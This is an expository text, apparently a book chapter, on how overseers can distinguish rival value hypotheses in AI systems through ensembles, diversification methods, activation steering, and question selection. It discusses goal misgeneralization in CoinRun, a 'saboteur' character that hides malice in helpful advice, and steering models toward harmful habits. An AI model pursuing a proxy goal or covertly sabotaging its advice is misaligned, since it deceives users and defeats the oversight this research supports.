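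An error shared by most models does less harm when an overseer compares the models' answers than when the models vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave fifteen models multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. An overseer who could recognize the right answer would therefore nearly always have found it among the models' answers, provided the designers hadn't discarded minority answers. Nobody has a comparable figure for values.

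Shared errors may also weaken query by committee, which chooses questions by how much an ensemble's members disagree. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which this method worked no better for language reward models than choosing questions at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they came from the same pretrained model.

### The explanation a single model settles on

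Shared tendencies matter even more if models lean toward the wrong explanation of ambiguous data. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, and these doctors all happen to practice family medicine. A healthcare assistant could conclude that the person wants explanations or that they want family doctors.

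The benchmark deliberately creates such coincidences. Each prompt lists 5, 20 or 40 choices that one user made between two AI agents. The preferred agent always combines the same value with the same surface trait. For example, it might always avoid harm and use formal language, while the rejected agent favors justice and uses informal language. A test question then swaps the traits, and the model must predict whether this user would choose harm avoidance in informal language or justice in formal language.

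Across nine models, the prediction followed the value 30% of the time on average. Every model scored below the 50% expected by chance, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Explicit instructions to follow the value raised the rate, but it stayed below 50%.

The "training" here is a set of examples in a prompt, with no change to the weights, so the result concerns how models interpret a person's choices, not which goals they acquire in training. The choices also fit both explanations equally well, and a user might really care about formal language. But all nine models leaned toward the surface explanation, so a designer who asked each for its best guess about the user would often get nine versions of that explanation, and the overseer would not see the other one.

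### Training models to disagree

Changing only the random seed gives too little variety, so some researchers train the ensemble's members to differ. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates the problem with training photos of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background both label every photo correctly. Networks tend to learn whichever rule is simpler, so the members of an ordinary ensemble tend to learn the same one.

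Their method, DivDis, uses one network with several heads. Besides the labeled photos, it needs unlabeled ones in which the animals and backgrounds come in other combinations. If fᵢ is head i and ŷᵢ its prediction, training minimizes

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)).

L(fᵢ) is head i's error on the labeled data, so every head has to fit the labels. I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) is the *mutual information* between two heads' predictions on the unlabeled data, or how much you can learn about one head's answer from the other's. It equals KL(p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ)p(ŷⱼ)), which is zero when the answers are independent. The last term keeps the proportions of each head's answers close to an expected distribution p(y), so that no head gives the same answer to every unlabeled photo. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance among the three terms.

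Rewarding the heads for disagreeing would not ensure that they learn different features, because a head that always gives the opposite of another head's answer uses the same features. Suppose each head answers "cow" for half of the unlabeled photos. Their mutual information is 1 bit whether they always agree or always disagree, because in both cases one head's answer reveals the other's. It is zero when all four combinations of answers are equally common, as they would be for an animal detector and a background detector if the photos mix animals and backgrounds evenly.

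Once the heads differ, a person chooses between them:

1. The program ranks the unlabeled examples by the total difference between the heads' predictions, Σᵢ≠ⱼ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|.
2. A person labels the few examples at the top of the ranking.
3. The program keeps the head that gets the most of these right.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photos of water birds and land birds, with training data that showed water birds only on water and land birds only on land. They measured accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. With two heads and 16 labels, DivDis reached 82.4%, while an ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%. Adding the selection step to the ordinary ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, presumably because neither network had learned to classify by the bird. DivDis with 4 labels also beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128 labels.

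A person can sometimes choose the right head without labeling anything. In another test, each input joined a handwritten digit to a photo of a car or truck, and the digit always matched the vehicle in training. Both heads gave the same label for one training image, but a heat map showed that one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Anyone who knows the task is about vehicles could pick the right head from that single image. This is close to a contrast, but it shows the overseer different reasons for the same answer instead of different behavior.

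### How much disagreement to ask for

*Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduced D-BAT, a method related to DivDis. It trains models one after another, each to fit the labels and to disagree with the earlier models on as much unlabeled data as possible. Both methods make an assumption about how often the correct rule and the wrong one disagree on that data. DivDis works best when the two rules disagree on half of the examples, and D-BAT works best when they disagree on all of them.

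In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) proved for a simple two-dimensional task that how well diversification methods work depends on the unlabeled data. They confirmed this on image data, where accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the unlabeled data moved away from a method's ideal. In the two-dimensional task, when the two rules that fit the labeled data disagreed on half of the unlabeled data, D-BAT's second model became the exact opposite of its first.

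Designers rarely know this rate in advance, because it depends on the rule they are trying to find. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) requires only a lower bound on it. ACE stands for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, which means extending a concept learned in one setting to a new one. Two heads giving yes-or-no answers can disagree in two ways, yes/no and no/yes. For each pattern, ACE finds the unlabeled examples on which the heads are already most likely to disagree that way and trains them to disagree more confidently. Given 1,000 unlabeled images and a lower bound of 10%, it would train the heads to disagree on 50 images for each pattern and would not do so on the other 900.

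Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets, varying how often the two rules disagreed. With its lower bound on that rate set to 10%, ACE did best when the true rate was 10%, but its advantage shrank as the rate rose. With the bound set to 50%, it did best at rates of 50% or more and poorly below that. The lower bound is easier to guess than the exact rate, but a bad guess still makes ACE perform worse.

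### Choosing between two goals in CoinRun

These experiments concern labels for images and text. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied an earlier version of ACE to goals. It used the game of the same name, in which Langosco and colleagues' agent had ignored a coin moved from its usual place.

Their agent first trained in levels with the coin at the right-hand end, where it received rewards. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without any reward, and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. The program could then show an overseer two images, one that scored highly under each candidate. The overseer's choice between them supplied one bit of information.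 The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

Armstrong and colleagues tested each agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random, with jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Maximizes the average of both candidates, no human answer | 65.42% |
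| Maximizes the candidate that the overseer chose | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the final result as more than a fourfold improvement over the standard agent, based on a gain of 16.20 percentage points over the agent that moves right at random, compared with 3.63 for the standard agent. In coins collected, the improvement is about 21%. The overseer's one bit accounts for 6.28 points, the difference between the last two rows. The standard agent had no extra training in the new levels, so part of its deficit may come from lack of practice there rather than from the wrong goal. But the agent that used the overseer's choice turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall.

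The CoinRun experiment is one of the clearest demonstrations of the whole procedure, from two explanations of the same rewards to a corrected agent. It is also an easy case, because there are exactly two obvious goals and they look different in a single image. The 2023 paper calls ACE proprietary and doesn't explain how it works. The 2025 paper details the method for yes-or-no classifiers and notes that a patent is pending, but it doesn't cover the game-playing agent. Outside researchers can therefore test the idea, but they would have to fill in parts of the experiment themselves.

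### Differences that matter to nobody

Lee and colleagues trained 20 candidate heads on a two-dimensional task and found that together they covered the whole range of straight-line rules that fit the labels. But on harder problems, Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from using more than two candidates.

One reason is that the data fit many hypotheses that no one cares about. The parcel robot's deliveries in building A are consistent with a penalty for private rooms, but also with a penalty for blue carpet or for passing an even number of doors. A training method that rewards difference does not favor the first over the others. An overseer who compares a route that avoids blue carpet with one that doesn't will learn nothing about the values in question, and will have less time for useful comparisons.

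The choice of network largely determines which differences appear. When Benoit and colleagues replaced the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best, accuracy fell by up to 20 points on standard tests. By changing the unlabeled data, they could make one architecture succeed while another did no better than chance, and then reverse the result. Adding more candidates didn't make up for a poor choice of network.

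ACE deals with irrelevant differences by requiring its heads to disagree confidently, which tends to put their boundaries in sparse regions of the data, where few examples are borderline. Daniels and colleagues assume that the boundaries of human concepts also lie in such regions. That seems plausible for cows and camels but is less obvious for values, where the borderline cases may be exactly the ones people disagree about.

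Another drawback of training heads to differ is that the share of heads that choose a route doesn't estimate a probability, as a share of posterior samples does. If designers train ten heads to differ and three of them avoid private rooms, 30% isn't an estimate of how likely people are to care about privacy. Designers have to get the probabilities of these candidate values from another source, such as a prior or the overseer's answers.

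### What further training does to rival policies

A single language model can also hold several policies at once and switch between them from one answer to the next. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built such models in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* to study how training affects them. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, on equal numbers of transcripts from two invented characters. Alice answers correctly when a question is labeled A and refuses when it is labeled B. Bob does the reverse. The resulting model answered as each character about half the time.

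They then applied reinforcement learning on questions labeled A, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labeled A rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on those labeled B fell from 40% to zero, even though the questions differed only in the label. Training on B had the opposite effect. A version with twenty policies and six labels behaved similarly, with about 60% accuracy on the three labels used in training and zero on the other three.

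In those experiments, the training reward favors one policy over the rest. When several policies earn the same reward, their starting shares decide the outcome. Let wᵢ be the probability that the model follows policy i, with wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ), and let rᵢ be that policy's average reward in training. If the policies themselves stay fixed and training adjusts only the η values to raise the model's average reward r̄ = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ, each one changes at the rate

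dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

Policies with less than the highest reward eventually disappear. Among those tied for the highest reward, the rate is proportional to wᵢ, so a policy that starts with a larger share pulls further ahead.

Suppose the parcel robot follows H1, H2 and H3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In building A all three earn the same reward, so every rᵢ equals r̄ and the probabilities don't change. Now suppose it trains in building B with a reward for speed. H1 and H3 both take the faster route, P, so H2's probability falls. A Bayesian update would keep the odds between H1 and H3 at 5 to 2, because the evidence doesn't distinguish them. Under the equation above, the odds in favor of H1 keep growing, and with enough training its probability approaches 1. The robot would appear to have learned that people don't mind collisions, even though no delivery had tested this.

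Barzdukas and colleagues observed something similar in a model built from transcripts of three policies. The policies answered questions dated up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones, and they made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the transcripts, respectively. Training on 2025 questions rewarded the 2025 and 2026 policies equally, and the 2025 policy, which had started with the larger share, rose to 81%. Further training on 2026 questions raised the 2026 policy to 96%. Each round fixed the failure that the developers could see, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero.

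The setup is deliberately artificial, with a label on every question and policies that are easy to tell apart, so it shows that such failures can happen but not how common they are. It still gives anyone who plans to show rival candidates to an overseer a good reason to save copies before further training, because that training can remove a candidate that fits all the evidence as well as the one that remains.

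## Steering one model toward different values

Training separate models is expensive, and designers can't fully control how the models end up differing. They can instead take one language model and push it toward one value at a time, which researchers call *steering*. Each value hypothesis is then a statement, such as "protect people's privacy" or "save people time", and the contrast is between the model's answers to the same request under each statement. Designers know what each candidate should stand for, but they can only steer toward values they have thought of.

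They can put the value in the model's instructions, alter its internal calculations while it writes, or fine-tune it lightly.

### Instructions and written principles

The simplest method is to name a value in the prompt and ask the model to prioritize it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, using dilemmas in which two values conflict. The 19 values came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, and a survey had measured how much real people cared about each one. When the prompt described a person's priorities on all 19, the values in the model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.29 with those priorities. The correlation was 0.37 when the prompt named only the two values most relevant to the person and the dilemma, plus up to two to play down,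 and 0.13 when it included no information about the person.

A short, specific value hypothesis therefore seems to work better than a complete one. But another language model chose the relevant values for each dilemma, so any value it overlooked was left out of the prompt. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of an instruction to emphasize a value varied twofold across natural phrasings, so designers should try several phrasings before concluding that two values lead to different answers.

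A value hypothesis can also be a list of principles. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each of 11 characters in about ten first-person statements. The characters include a gentle assistant that loves all living beings and a saboteur that hides malice in helpful advice. Such a list can go into a prompt or be the basis for fine-tuning.

### Adding a vector to the model's activations

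At each layer, a language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called *activations*, often several thousand of them. *Activation steering* changes these numbers directly.

1. Collect n pairs of texts. In each pair, xᵢ⁺ expresses the value and xᵢ⁻ doesn't. For privacy, both texts might answer a request for a colleague's home address, with only one protecting the colleague.
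2. Run every text through the model and record the activations h(x) at a chosen layer, often at the last token.
3. Average the differences to get the steering vector, v = (1/n) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]. Whatever the two texts in a pair share, such as their topic, largely cancels out. Researchers usually rescale v to length 1.
4. While the model writes its answer, replace the activations h at that layer with h′ = h + αv.

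The coefficient α sets the strength of the steering. At zero the model is unchanged, a positive α pushes it toward the value, and a negative α pushes it away. Pan and colleagues chose α so that the added vector was about 15% as large as the activations themselves. If α is too large, the model's text gets worse. Even at moderate strengths, moving the activations in a straight line can put the model in states it wouldn't naturally reach. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that straight-line steering can make probability jump between concepts that aren't neighbors, or onto unrelated words. Steering along the curved path of the model's natural activations gave smoother changes.

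α is also hard to interpret as a trade-off. A reward function can specify how many extra minutes the parcel robot should spend to avoid a private room, and an instruction can state the same number, but α has no such unit. An answer steered toward privacy at one strength shows a single point on an unlabeled scale. Designers could show answers at several strengths, so that an overseer doesn't reject privacy when the only problem is too much of it.

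*Persona vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) apply this method to character traits. The model writes its own answers under prompts that encourage or discourage a trait, a judge model scores them, and the vector is the difference in mean activations between the two groups. In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) extracted vectors for eight harmful habits in emotional support conversations, using 40 questions per trait and three answers to each. Even a single vector at α = 2 could make answers incoherent. To combine the vectors, they kept only the part of each that lay within the main range of the model's activations on 500 prompts, and reduced α to between 1 and 1.5. The steered models gave significantly more harmful answers than the originals. Designers could use the same method to show an overseer a candidate they expect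 the overseer to reject.

### Light fine-tuning

Designers can also train a small LoRA adapter for each value and leave the original weights unchanged. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did this with direct preference optimization, which takes two answers to the same question and makes the one that expresses the value more probable relative to the other.

Maiya and colleagues trained a model on each of their lists of principles. A larger model wrote the preferred answers with the principles in its prompt, and the model in training wrote the rejected answers without them. After this first round, the model produced the data for a second round: 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself.

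The change was measured by asking each model to adopt one of two traits without naming it, then having a judge model work out which it had chosen. Repeating this with about 150 traits gave a ranking of each model's preferences. The rankings of three different models had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the same principles. The written principles thus largely determined the character, whichever model was used. The method could also separate similar hypotheses. Training on the flourishing of humanity led to more concern with ethics and less flattery than training on love for all living beings, which led to a gentler and more contemplative character.

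### Cost, reversibility and effect

| Method | Preparation for each value | Extra work per answer | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Write a sentence or a list of principles | Process a longer prompt | Delete the text |
| Activation steering | Collect paired texts, run them through the model, choose a layer and a strength | Add a vector at each token | Set α to zero |
| Light fine-tuning | Collect paired answers and train an adapter | Little or none | Remove the adapter |

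Outside testers who can reach a model only through text can steer it only with instructions. Activation steering requires access to the model's internal states, while fine-tuning requires its weights or a service that trains adapters on them.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared all three using 152 people's value profiles. One language model rated the values each answer expressed, and another scored the answer's reasoning from 1 to 5.

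| Method | Correlation with the person's values | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Instruction naming the relevant values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering | 0.34 | 3.46 |
| Light fine-tuning | 0.38 | 3.70 |
| Activation steering and instruction | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Light fine-tuning and instruction | 0.52 | 3.41 |

The three methods did about equally well on their own, so an instruction is the obvious place to start. More elaborate activation steering can do better. The best method in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) steered every layer and computed a separate strength for each activation. It made all three models tested express the target traits more strongly than prompting did, at the same level of coherence.

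Overseers may hardly notice the change. In a separate test by Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 51 participants rated how strongly answers expressed particular values on a scale from 1 to 6. Naming two values in the prompt raised the ratings for those values from 4.44 to 4.62, a small but statistically significant difference. The participants did not rate the answers produced after fine-tuning, in which the values may be more obvious.

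Steering also moves models further toward some values than others. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had the least success with power, status and achievement, probably because training had made the model cautious and considerate. *PERSONA* (2026) likewise reports that some traits resist steering because of safety training, while traits that training already favors soon reach a ceiling. An overseer comparing kindness with ambition might therefore see kindness expressed strongly but ambition only weakly. There is sometimes a workaround. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), a persona vector from a related fine-tuned model worked for a trait that the standard recipe could not extract.

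### What a steered answer is evidence of

A steered answer shows what a model does when pushed toward a value. A model trained on that value may behave differently, especially on topics its training didn't cover.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice on one topic and measured how often they gave it on others. If p is the rate on the training topic and q the rate on a new one, they found that

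Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ a + bΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. For a given pair of topics, roughly the same a and b held across models and most training settings. The line also predicted rates for models left out of the fit, with a median R² of 0.94 for excessive flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe advice.

The slope b for unsafe advice depended on which layers were trained. Training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63 from medicine to home repairs, and training only the last three gave 0.37. Activation steering did not reproduce this pattern. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering at middle layers produced the most unsafe advice, and the slope did not fall at deeper layers. A steered model and a fine-tuned one can therefore behave alike on medical questions but differently on home repairs.

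Steering also puts a model into states that ordinary use doesn't produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt produces the same activations as steering. They reason that a model accepts a finite number of prompts, so the activations from those prompts are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a vector almost always gives a point between them. Even if someone chooses a vector to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely diverge at the next.

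This is weaker evidence against steering than it might seem, because the theorem requires an exact match. It therefore also applies to adding a tiny random vector that doesn't change the answer. Slightly different activations can lead to the same words. Still, given the theorem, a steered answer doesn't prove that some prompt would produce the same internal state.

An instruction can steer a model without editing its weights or activations, but the model may only be playing a role. Maiya and colleagues found that their fine-tuned characters resisted prompts designed to break the role better than characters created by instructions or activation steering did.

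The method should depend on what the overseer has to judge. An instruction may be enough to illustrate what "privacy first" would mean in a particular case. If designers plan to train a system on that value, they should fine-tune a copy and show overseers its behavior. Liu and colleagues found that training on one value can shift others in ways that the value's written description doesn't predict.

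### Whether related values move as expected

Researchers can use Schwartz's theory of values to test whether a steering vector captures a value or merely selects the right answers. The theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity far apart. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 20 values spaced 18° apart. If two values are k steps apart, the predicted similarity of their vectors is cos(18° × k), which is 0.95 for neighbors, 0 at five steps and −1 for opposites.

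They built a set of about 26,000 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value and a neutral answer. They sampled 200 examples per value and extracted vectors with seven methods. Four methods use differences between activations, as in the recipe above, and the other three adjust a vector until the model favors the desired answers. The table shows the results for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, before instruction tuning. Accuracy is how often the model picks the answer that expresses the target value over the neutral one.

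| Method | Source of the vector | Gain in accuracy (points) | Correlation with the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Activation differences | 10.0 | 0.51 |
| CAA (the recipe above) | Activation differences | 11.7 | 0.46 |
| SphericalSteer | Activation differences | 9.4 | 0.40 |
| ODESteer | Activation differences | 9.7 | 0.27 |
| BiPO | Desired answers | 8.9 | 0.12 |
| OPT | Desired answers | 9.6 | 0.11 |
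| COLD-Steer | Desired answers | 5.5 | 0.03 |

OPT improved accuracy about as much as SAS, but its vectors hardly matched the circle. The unsteered model's raw activations matched it better, at 0.22. Abootorabi and colleagues then steered toward each value and measured the effect on the other 19. Vectors that matched the circle tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones, while other vectors had less predictable effects, a difference that a designer who checked only the target value would have missed.

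The contrast between accuracy and geometry was weaker on Llama-3.1-8B, where the three methods that best matched the circle gained 18 to 20 points and the rest gained 6 to 8. Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, weakened the match from 0.51 to 0.33 for SAS and from 0.46 to 0.24 for CAA. This matters because overseers usually need to judge assistants.

The test can also miss a side effect that all the vectors share. Abootorabi and colleagues subtract the average of all 20 vectors before comparing them, and they similarly remove average effects from the transfer results. The vectors could therefore pass the test even if each one made the model express every value more strongly.

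Pan and colleagues looked for that kind of spillover using four values in questions about climate change. A judge model compared steered answers with unsteered ones and chose the one that emphasized a given value more, so 50% means no effect. With ordinary steering, the judge chose the steered answer 55.2% of the time for the target value and 49.4% for the other three. The ordinary steering vectors also overlapped heavily.

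Suppose the privacy and safety vectors each have length 1 and a dot product of 0.7. Because the vectors overlap, adding one unit of privacy also moves the activations 0.7 units along the safety vector. If designers instead add 1.96 units of privacy and subtract 1.37 units of safety, the activations move one unit along privacy and none along safety. In general, let G contain the dot products of every pair of vectors and w the emphasis requested for each value. The strengths that correct for the overlap are α = G⁻¹w.

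This correction raised the target figure only to 56.8% but lowered the figure for the other values to 42.9%, so most of the improvement came from de-emphasizing the other values. In a contrast, that could make a candidate seem to give those values less weight than its hypothesis does. Instructing the model to emphasize the target value separated that value from the others about as well as corrected steering did, and combining the two worked better than either alone.

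*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured 67 behaviors in three models and found that steering each behavior changed roughly 22 to 33 others. The similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in these side effects. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A correction based only on dot products can't account for this asymmetry, because the dot product of two vectors is the same in either order.

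Much of the variation followed one pattern, from detailed explanations and initiative to terse answers. An overseer who picks the privacy answer may therefore just be picking the more thorough one. Without steering the model first, Ong and colleagues correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behavior in 68 to 78% of cases. Designers could use these predictions to decide what to check before they show a contrast.

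Safety behavior needs a separate check. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found that persona vectors appeared to be partly entangled with a model's tendency to refuse requests. This mostly made the models safer, except for Llama when the trait was sycophancy.

### Checking coherence, specificity and new material

Designers can spot some bad vectors before generating any answers. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering works better when the differences from individual pairs point in similar directions. If they point in many directions, their average represents few of them well. Designers can measure how closely the directions agree by averaging the cosine similarity between each difference and v.

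They then need to check that the steered text still makes sense. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* reports that pushing models away from unwanted traits usually kept coherence above 89%, but pushing Llama away from hallucination lowered it to 40%. Finding a steering strength that works takes many attempts. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) shortens the search by using the model's internal states during the first few tokens to predict whether steering will succeed. Its predictor scored about 0.7 out of 1 on concepts it had not seen.

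A change in behavior doesn't prove that the vector represents the intended value. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from flattering users at the expense of the truth. It had a larger effect than any of 320 random vectors that disturbed the model's output on unrelated text by the same amount. They also rebuilt the vector 320 times from the same pairs of texts, randomly swapping which text in each pair counted as positive. Four of these versions did better than the real vector, so it failed their strict test. But all four pointed in nearly the same direction as the original, so the result doesn't settle whether the effect was specific to flattery.

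Finally, the effect should hold on new questions and topics. When Luo and colleagues tested steering on independent data, it shifted the underlying preference scores in Qwen but did not reliably improve accuracy in any of the models they selected. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that results vary with the concept, the prompt format, the dataset and the layer. Tests should also cover what the model chooses, because steering may change its tone without changing its decisions. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) measures the two separately, for example by recording how strongly an answer expresses a trait and how much money the model shares in an economic game.

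### Steering toward values inferred from a survey

So far, designers have supplied the values. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) instead infers them from a person's survey answers. One network turns the answers into a posterior over 32 numbers that represent the person's values, with a bell curve of mean μ and standard deviation σ for each number. A second network converts μ into a steering vector, which *VISTA* adds to the activations at layer 10 of Llama-3-8B.

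The program learned from US and UK respondents to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics and immigration. It predicted new respondents' held-out answers 2.6 percentage points more accurately than the same model with all of each respondent's known answers in its prompt. On the questions that divided people most, the two methods were about equally accurate.

The program also uses the posterior to choose which questions to ask. It stopped after an average of 8 out of 131 questions and still achieved about 94% of the improvement from a full set of answers. On a second survey, however, steering reduced accuracy by 3.7 points in cases where the person agreed with the majority.

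VISTA has a distribution over values but doesn't show people rival samples from it. The program draws 64 samples to choose the next question, then steers with only the posterior mean. Designers could instead draw several samples z = μ + σε, with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution, convert each into a steering vector and generate an answer from each. They could then group matching answers and show one from each group, as they would with the parcel robot's routes. Comparing these answers would probably be most useful after only a few survey questions, while the posterior is still wide.

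Xu and colleagues have not tested this, and the design would need some changes. The network that produces steering vectors takes posterior means as input, so it may handle samples far from the mean badly. A single bell curve also fits poorly when a person's answers are consistent with two very different sets of values, because its mean can fall between them and describe neither. The steering vectors also only select among fixed answers. For written responses, Xu and colleagues trained another network that adds 16 artificial tokens to the start of the model's input, but that network also uses a single estimate of the person's values.

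## Finding situations where the candidates act differently

Posterior sampling, ensembles and steering all produce candidate values, but an overseer can't tell the candidates apart by watching them in a place like building A, where they all act alike. There are usually too many possible situations to check by hand, so a program can score each one and show the overseer the one that scores highest.

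### How much an answer would reveal

The usual score is *information gain*, which is how much one answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the value hypotheses. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of hypothesis i. Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. The parcel robot's designers start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for H1, H2 and H3, which gives an entropy of 1.485 bits.

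Suppose the overseer never makes a mistake. In building B, the overseer picks route P with probability 0.7. That leaves H1 at 0.71 and H3 at 0.29, with an entropy of 0.863 bits. With probability 0.3 the overseer picks Q, which leaves only H2, with an entropy of 0 bits. The expected remaining entropy is 0.7 × 0.863 ≈ 0.604 bits, so the information gain is 1.485 − 0.604 = 0.881 bits.

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, use an equivalent formula that starts from the possible answers:

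gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | hypothesis)].

The first term is the uncertainty about what the overseer will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the right hypothesis were known, averaged over the hypotheses. If the overseer makes no errors, the second term is zero, so the gain is the entropy of the answers.

| Building | Probability of each answer | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
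| A | The same route for all three: 1 | 0 bits |
| B | P: 0.7, Q: 0.3 | 0.88 bits |
| C | P: 0.5, Q: 0.3, R: 0.2 | 1.49 bits |

The second term matters when the overseer sometimes errs. If two routes are equally good under every hypothesis, the overseer is equally likely to choose either. Both terms are then one bit, so the question provides no information. If the overseer is as unreliable as the couriers were at β = 0.5, the gain in building B falls from 0.88 to 0.38 bits.

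### Counting the cost of a wrong choice

Information gain does not depend on how much a disagreement matters. Suppose the robot will also work in buildings D and E. The table gives the cost of each route, with the lowest under each hypothesis in bold.

| Building, route | Minutes | Private rooms | Expected collisions | Cost under H1 | Cost under H2 | Cost under H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, P | 6 | 1 | 0 | **6** | 10 | **6** |
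| D, Q | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | **9** | 9 |
| E, P | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | **6** | **6** | 31 |
| E, Q | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | **9** |

Building D separates H2 from the other two hypotheses, and building E separates H3 from the other two. If H2 and H3 each had a probability of 0.25, asking about either building would yield 0.81 bits of information. But a robot that follows H1 takes P in both buildings, and its regret is 1 in D if people want H2 and 22 in E if they want H3. With the original probabilities, the question about D has the higher information gain, at 0.88 bits compared with 0.72 for E, although it is the less important question.

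Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, choose questions by regret instead. They measure it as a ratio of costs, not a difference. For two hypotheses with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the score is

p₁p₂ [c₂(route 1)/c₂(route 2) + c₁(route 2)/c₁(route 1)],

where route 1 is the best route under the first hypothesis and c₁ is the cost according to that hypothesis, and likewise for the second. The program shows the user the two routes with the highest score. Wilde and colleagues use the score to pick routes within one task, but it can also rank buildings. H1 and H2 score 0.5 × 0.3 × (10/9 + 9/6) ≈ 0.39 in building D. H1 and H3 score 0.5 × 0.2 × (31/9 + 9/6) ≈ 0.49 in building E, so the program would ask about collisions first.

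They argue that many different weights lead to the same behavior, so a program can learn a lot about the weights without learning anything useful about what to do. They compared the two kinds of selection on simulated users who answered ten questions. In a driving task with four features, both led to equally good driving, although selection by information learned the weights more accurately. Selection by regret did better on larger problems. For a mobile robot with 18 marked areas to seek out or avoid, it found the best path in nearly every trial after five questions. With selection by information, the average path was still about 15% worse than the best one after eight questions.

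High-regret questions may also be easier to answer. In the four-feature driving task, the simulated users answered 94% of regret-based questions and 84% of information-based ones correctly. This difference comes largely from the simulation's design, in which users make fewer mistakes when the options differ more in how well they fit the users' preferences. Wilde and colleagues left a study with real users to future work.

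### Asking a designer to compare reward functions

A program can also learn more from a familiar environment by limiting the answers it accepts. In ordinary inverse reward design, the designer may write any reward function, so the choice reveals only which behavior is best in training. Mindermann and colleagues instead have the designer choose from a small set of reward functions, which can force a comparison between behaviors that are not the best.

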